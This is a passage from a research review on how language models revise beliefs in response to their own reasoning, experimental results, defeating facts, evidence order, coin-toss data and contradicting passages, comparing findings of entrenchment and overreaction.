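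With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. Over a single step of reasoning, it averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 80% moves about 6 percentage points further up than one that starts at 20%, and the effect can build up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Debate gave less consistent results. For forecasting, 12 of its 18 scores were negative, though none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

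In forecasting, the setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, so the drift was probably more than a harmless change of tone, though tone could still explain part of it. A model may begin an answer cautiously and write more firmly as it approaches a conclusion, and a judge that sees only the text would record this as rising confidence. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people, which shows that different readers interpret the text similarly, but the text may still not reflect the probabilities behind the model's answers.

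The models also received no new outside evidence while they reasoned. He et al. say they studied only how models engage with their own reasoning, and leave how models respond to outside evidence for later work.

### Overreaction to experimental results

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested that response and found the opposite problem. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best candidate in seven sets of chemical and biological experiments whose results were already known. In each of ten rounds, a model picked 3 to 10 candidates and then saw their results. Some prompts gave the full chemical names, some used generic labels, and some disguised the task completely, with options such as car brands and birds.

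The researchers used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the models' reasoning, how likely the models considered each ingredient or setting to be part of the best candidate. They also inferred the models' beliefs from the candidates the models chose. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76. The researchers left one of the seven datasets out of this analysis because the models' beliefs about it were too hard to determine.

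Besides the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell:

movement = sum of the squared changes in the probabilities

uncertainty = 1 − sum of the squared probabilities

When a red ball moves the bag learner from 50–50 to 75–25, the movement is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.375. The two amounts needn't match after every observation, but a Bayesian's expected movement equals its expected fall in uncertainty. A learner that keeps switching between opinions moves a lot without becoming more certain.

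In the belief analysis, every model overreacted on both measures, on every dataset and with all three kinds of prompt. The first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later results did on average. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models replaced most of their initial beliefs in that first step, and that the findings rule out entrenchment on the prior.

They also corrected an error in the original score. If a judge happens to read the first belief as too high, the change that follows will look too low, so random reading errors can make a Bayesian appear to overreact. The expected score of a Bayesian is then

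−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the errors)

With standard deviations of 0.05 for the errors and 0.2 for the beliefs, this is about −0.06. The correction uses the belief from the round before, whose reading error is independent of the errors in the change. On a simulated Bayesian, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. This correction doesn't undermine the earlier finding of entrenchment, because independent errors push the score down and He and colleagues found mostly positive scores.

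An overconfident prior could still produce the same pattern as overreaction, particularly when the first results arrive. The check against a simulated Bayesian doesn't rule this out, because the simulated Bayesian had an accurate prior. But bad chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also overreacted when the prompts disguised the chemistry.

The claim that the models aren't entrenched in their beliefs applies only to evidence they saw. In one of the reaction datasets, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst), with or without reasoning and statistical tools. A model can overreact to every result it sees and still keep a wrong belief about an option it doesn't try.

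The models generally chose candidates close to those already in the prompt, even though 92% of the reasoning texts mentioned exploring. Telling them to explore made no difference. When Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results and let the model access the data only through a statistical tool, the model favored uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does.

### Recognising contrary evidence without revising

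Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when a new fact defeats it. A model might be told that members of a class normally have a property, asked whether a particular member has it, and then told that this member is an exception. After each new fact, the model answered yes, no or unknown. In some conversations, it also said whether the fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. The researchers used invented words throughout so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

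After answering yes to a claim, each model received a new fact that either supported or defeated the claim. The bias gap is the model's accuracy in the supporting case minus its accuracy in the defeating case. The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the nine models.

| Model | General rules with exceptions | Properties inherited through classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
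| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons. On general rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time after a fact defeated its conclusion.

GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these facts as weakening the claim, but answered correctly about the claim only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing without acting on the knowledge. But when they asked about the fact's effect before asking about the claim, the labels became much less accurate in most of the models they retested. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 97% to 26%. Its correct labels had apparently depended on having just answered the question about the claim, so they are weak evidence that the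 model separately understood the fact's effect and failed to use that understanding.

Inertia would also produce the gap that Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias. A model that always repeated its previous answer would answer correctly after every supporting fact and incorrectly after every defeating one, for a gap of 100 points, without favouring evidence that agreed with it. GPT-5-mini was usually wrong just after a defeating fact, but in conversations about general rules where the correct answer changed, it kept its initial answer throughout only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

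Extended thinking almost removed the gap in Qwen3-32B, but reasoning doesn't reliably remove it. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, still had a gap of 67 points on general rules.

### When the order of the evidence matters

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, checked whether models' verdicts depend on the order of the evidence, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian. They used trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Acting as the court, six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, received the evidence in three rounds, with either the most or the least incriminating evidence first, and gave a verdict after each.

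The models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias. Only the verdicts after the third round can establish it, because the two groups hadn't seen the same evidence until then. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with incriminating evidence first and 22% with it last, but a perfect Bayesian would also have given different verdicts at that point. Convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence, so the models did take the later evidence into account, but not enough to fully offset the earlier evidence.

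Language models may get worse at updating their beliefs as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' changes in belief and the changes Bayes' rule required during games with hidden information. The updates were roughly Bayesian, but the correlation declined as the games went on.

### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two learners can give the same probability but revise it by very different amounts after the next observation. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 50%. One more head raises the first forecast to 60% and the second only to 51%.

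Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the forecast the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they gave a model old evidence with a share π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a share κ of heads, and fitted

estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

weight = m × a / S

A Bayesian with a uniform prior estimates (nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2). The ratio a/S is then n/m and the weight is n, so 64 old tosses should count as much as 64 new ones.

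The experiment used nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Li and colleagues supplied the old evidence as a full record of coin tosses, a summary of the counts, a rate reported by a source with a stated track record, or an instruction to assume a particular rate. They usually followed it with sixteen new tosses. Then they asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely the next toss was to be heads. A Bayesian would give equivalent answers to the two questions.

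When asked to predict the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B still predicted the rate a source had reported, even after sixteen new observations. When asked to predict only the next toss, it revised that rate, giving the reported rate as much weight as 54 observations. A test that asked only about the next hundred tosses would have wrongly suggested that the model could not revise its belief.

The form of the evidence also affected how far the models moved. Across the nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test on six of the models, the researchers chose records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as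 the other.

Three of the open-weight models weighed the new evidence much more accurately when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. This gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether they were presented as a summary or a record. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 55% to 73% of the weight of a record.

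Li and colleagues propose that models work out how much evidence supports an answer from the text each time, rather than keeping track of it. They tested this with steering vectors, patterns added to a network's internal activity, which made the models answer as if they had seen more heads or more tails. After sixteen new tosses, two 8-billion-parameter models kept at most 12% and 24% of the added belief, compared with 42% and 43% of a belief based on real tosses. An unrelated passage of the same length did not remove the added belief. The faster loss after new tosses fits the proposal, since the prompt contained no tosses to support the added belief. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the added belief lasted about as well as one based on real tosses.

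The same uncertainty applies to facts implanted by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples and another directly on the target probability, so that both give the same prediction, and then comparing how quickly contrary evidence changes each model's prediction.

### Why the studies disagree about entrenchment

The studies differ in what the models received between the two measurements, and in how the researchers measured belief.

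| Study | What could change the belief | How researchers read the belief | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | The model's own reasoning | A judge's rating of the text | Entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | Results of chosen experiments | A judge's rating, and the model's choices | Overreaction |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Facts that support or defeat a rule | Yes, no or unknown | Too little revision |
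| Cheng and colleagues | Testimony in different orders | Verdicts | Early evidence counts for more |
| Li and colleagues | Coin tosses | Numerical estimates | Depends on wording and form |

Much of the disagreement could arise because models recompute their beliefs from the text. In the reasoning experiments, the text that accumulated was the model's own argument, so rereading it would tend to reinforce the initial view. In the laboratory tasks, the text was a growing table of results. In the conversations about invented classes, it included a single contrary fact, but also the stated rules and the model's earlier answers, which pointed the other way. This explanation is plausible, but the studies used different models as well as different tasks, so testing it requires an experiment that changes only one of these at a time.

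Entrenchment and overreaction also aren't strict opposites. Cheng and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Grether that works like tempering but has an exponent on the prior too:

posterior of H ∝ (prior of H)^α × (likelihood of H)^β

A learner gives its prior too much weight when α is above 1, and gives the evidence too much weight when β is above 1. A learner with α = 1.2 and β = 3 does both. In the example of the 80% belief, it ends up at 95% after a favourable result and 61% after an unfavourable one. Its average belief is 79.9%, almost the same as a Bayesian's, so a Martingale Score near zero doesn't guarantee good updating.

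In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models' probabilities were consistent with each other and whether the models could reach a known correct posterior. They found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating from a prompt.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of social pressure, rather than evidence, in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They had 12 models play real participants in a study of political opinions, then showed them other participants' opinions. Changes of opinion followed the group more closely in 11 of the models than in the people they were imitating. But a model playing a role may be acting as it expects a person to act, so this is weak evidence of how it would revise its own answers.

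### Strong priors and near-zero priors

None of these studies of belief change was designed to test near-zero priors. The forecasting questions, court cases and chemistry tasks involved initial opinions of varying strength. In the conversations with invented words, the beliefs came entirely from the prompt. The coin experiments used stated rates between 5% and 95%.

In the test closest to a zero prior, models were told to treat the coin's rate as exact, whatever the observations. No model revised an instructed rate when predicting the next hundred tosses, but four of the six that ran locally did when predicting the next toss. Keeping the rate is the right response to such an instruction, so the result reflects instruction-following as much as belief.

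Two learners can give a claim the same low probability and still respond very differently to evidence for it. Suppose one learner started with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of landing heads and has seen 98 tosses without a head. Another has seen no tosses, but its prior is centred on 1% and has the weight of a single observation. Both give heads a probability of 1% on the next toss. After one head, the first learner's forecast rises to 2% and the second's to 50.5%. To find out which learner a language model resembles, a researcher has to supply evidence of known strength as well as find a claim to which the model gives a low probability.

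In older experiments with flipped labels, researchers showed a model examples in which positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", then tested whether it adopted the new meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the early findings. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the reversed labels but smaller ones couldn't. Later work found that small models struggled even with hundreds of examples.

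A Bayesian would need far fewer than 200 reversed examples to conclude that the labels' meanings had been reversed. If the prior probability of reversal is one in a million, and 95% of examples are expected to be labelled correctly under whichever meaning applies, each reversed example favours the reversed meaning by 19 to 1. Five of them bring its odds above even. For the odds to remain below even after 200, the prior would have to be roughly one in 10^256. Random labelling couldn't easily explain the examples either, because it would reverse only about half of them.

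A small model that fails this test may not be adding up the evidence, even though it behaves as if it had excluded the reversed meaning. The coin experiments make this more likely, because when Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of tosses, the weight it gave to the earlier tosses hardly grew once there were more than 32 of them.

Model size isn't the only factor in how far a model moves. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flipped labels, for example replacing "hate" with "non-hate", in tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Every model learned something from the flipped examples, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The paper measured improvement as the number of examples grew, which is an easier standard to meet than completely overriding the labels' usual meaning.

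Other experiments give a model a passage that contradicts something it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several whose results seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the names in passages and found that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues found that models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes these differences to the quality and amount of evidence.

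More recent models can be too easy to persuade. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly when it needed to use its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge, apparently abandoning correct answers in favor of the passage.

Early work identified attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) that seemed to favour either what the model learned in training or the context it was given. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later experiments in which the same heads changed roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head therefore isn't a reliable way to make a model rely more on new information.

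The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compared facts that stay fixed with facts that change over time or that people dispute. The more changeable a fact was, the less a passage in the prompt influenced the models, and changeability predicted this influence better than the fact's popularity did. A sensible learner would usually rely more on the passage when a fact changes often, because a remembered answer is then more likely to be out of date.
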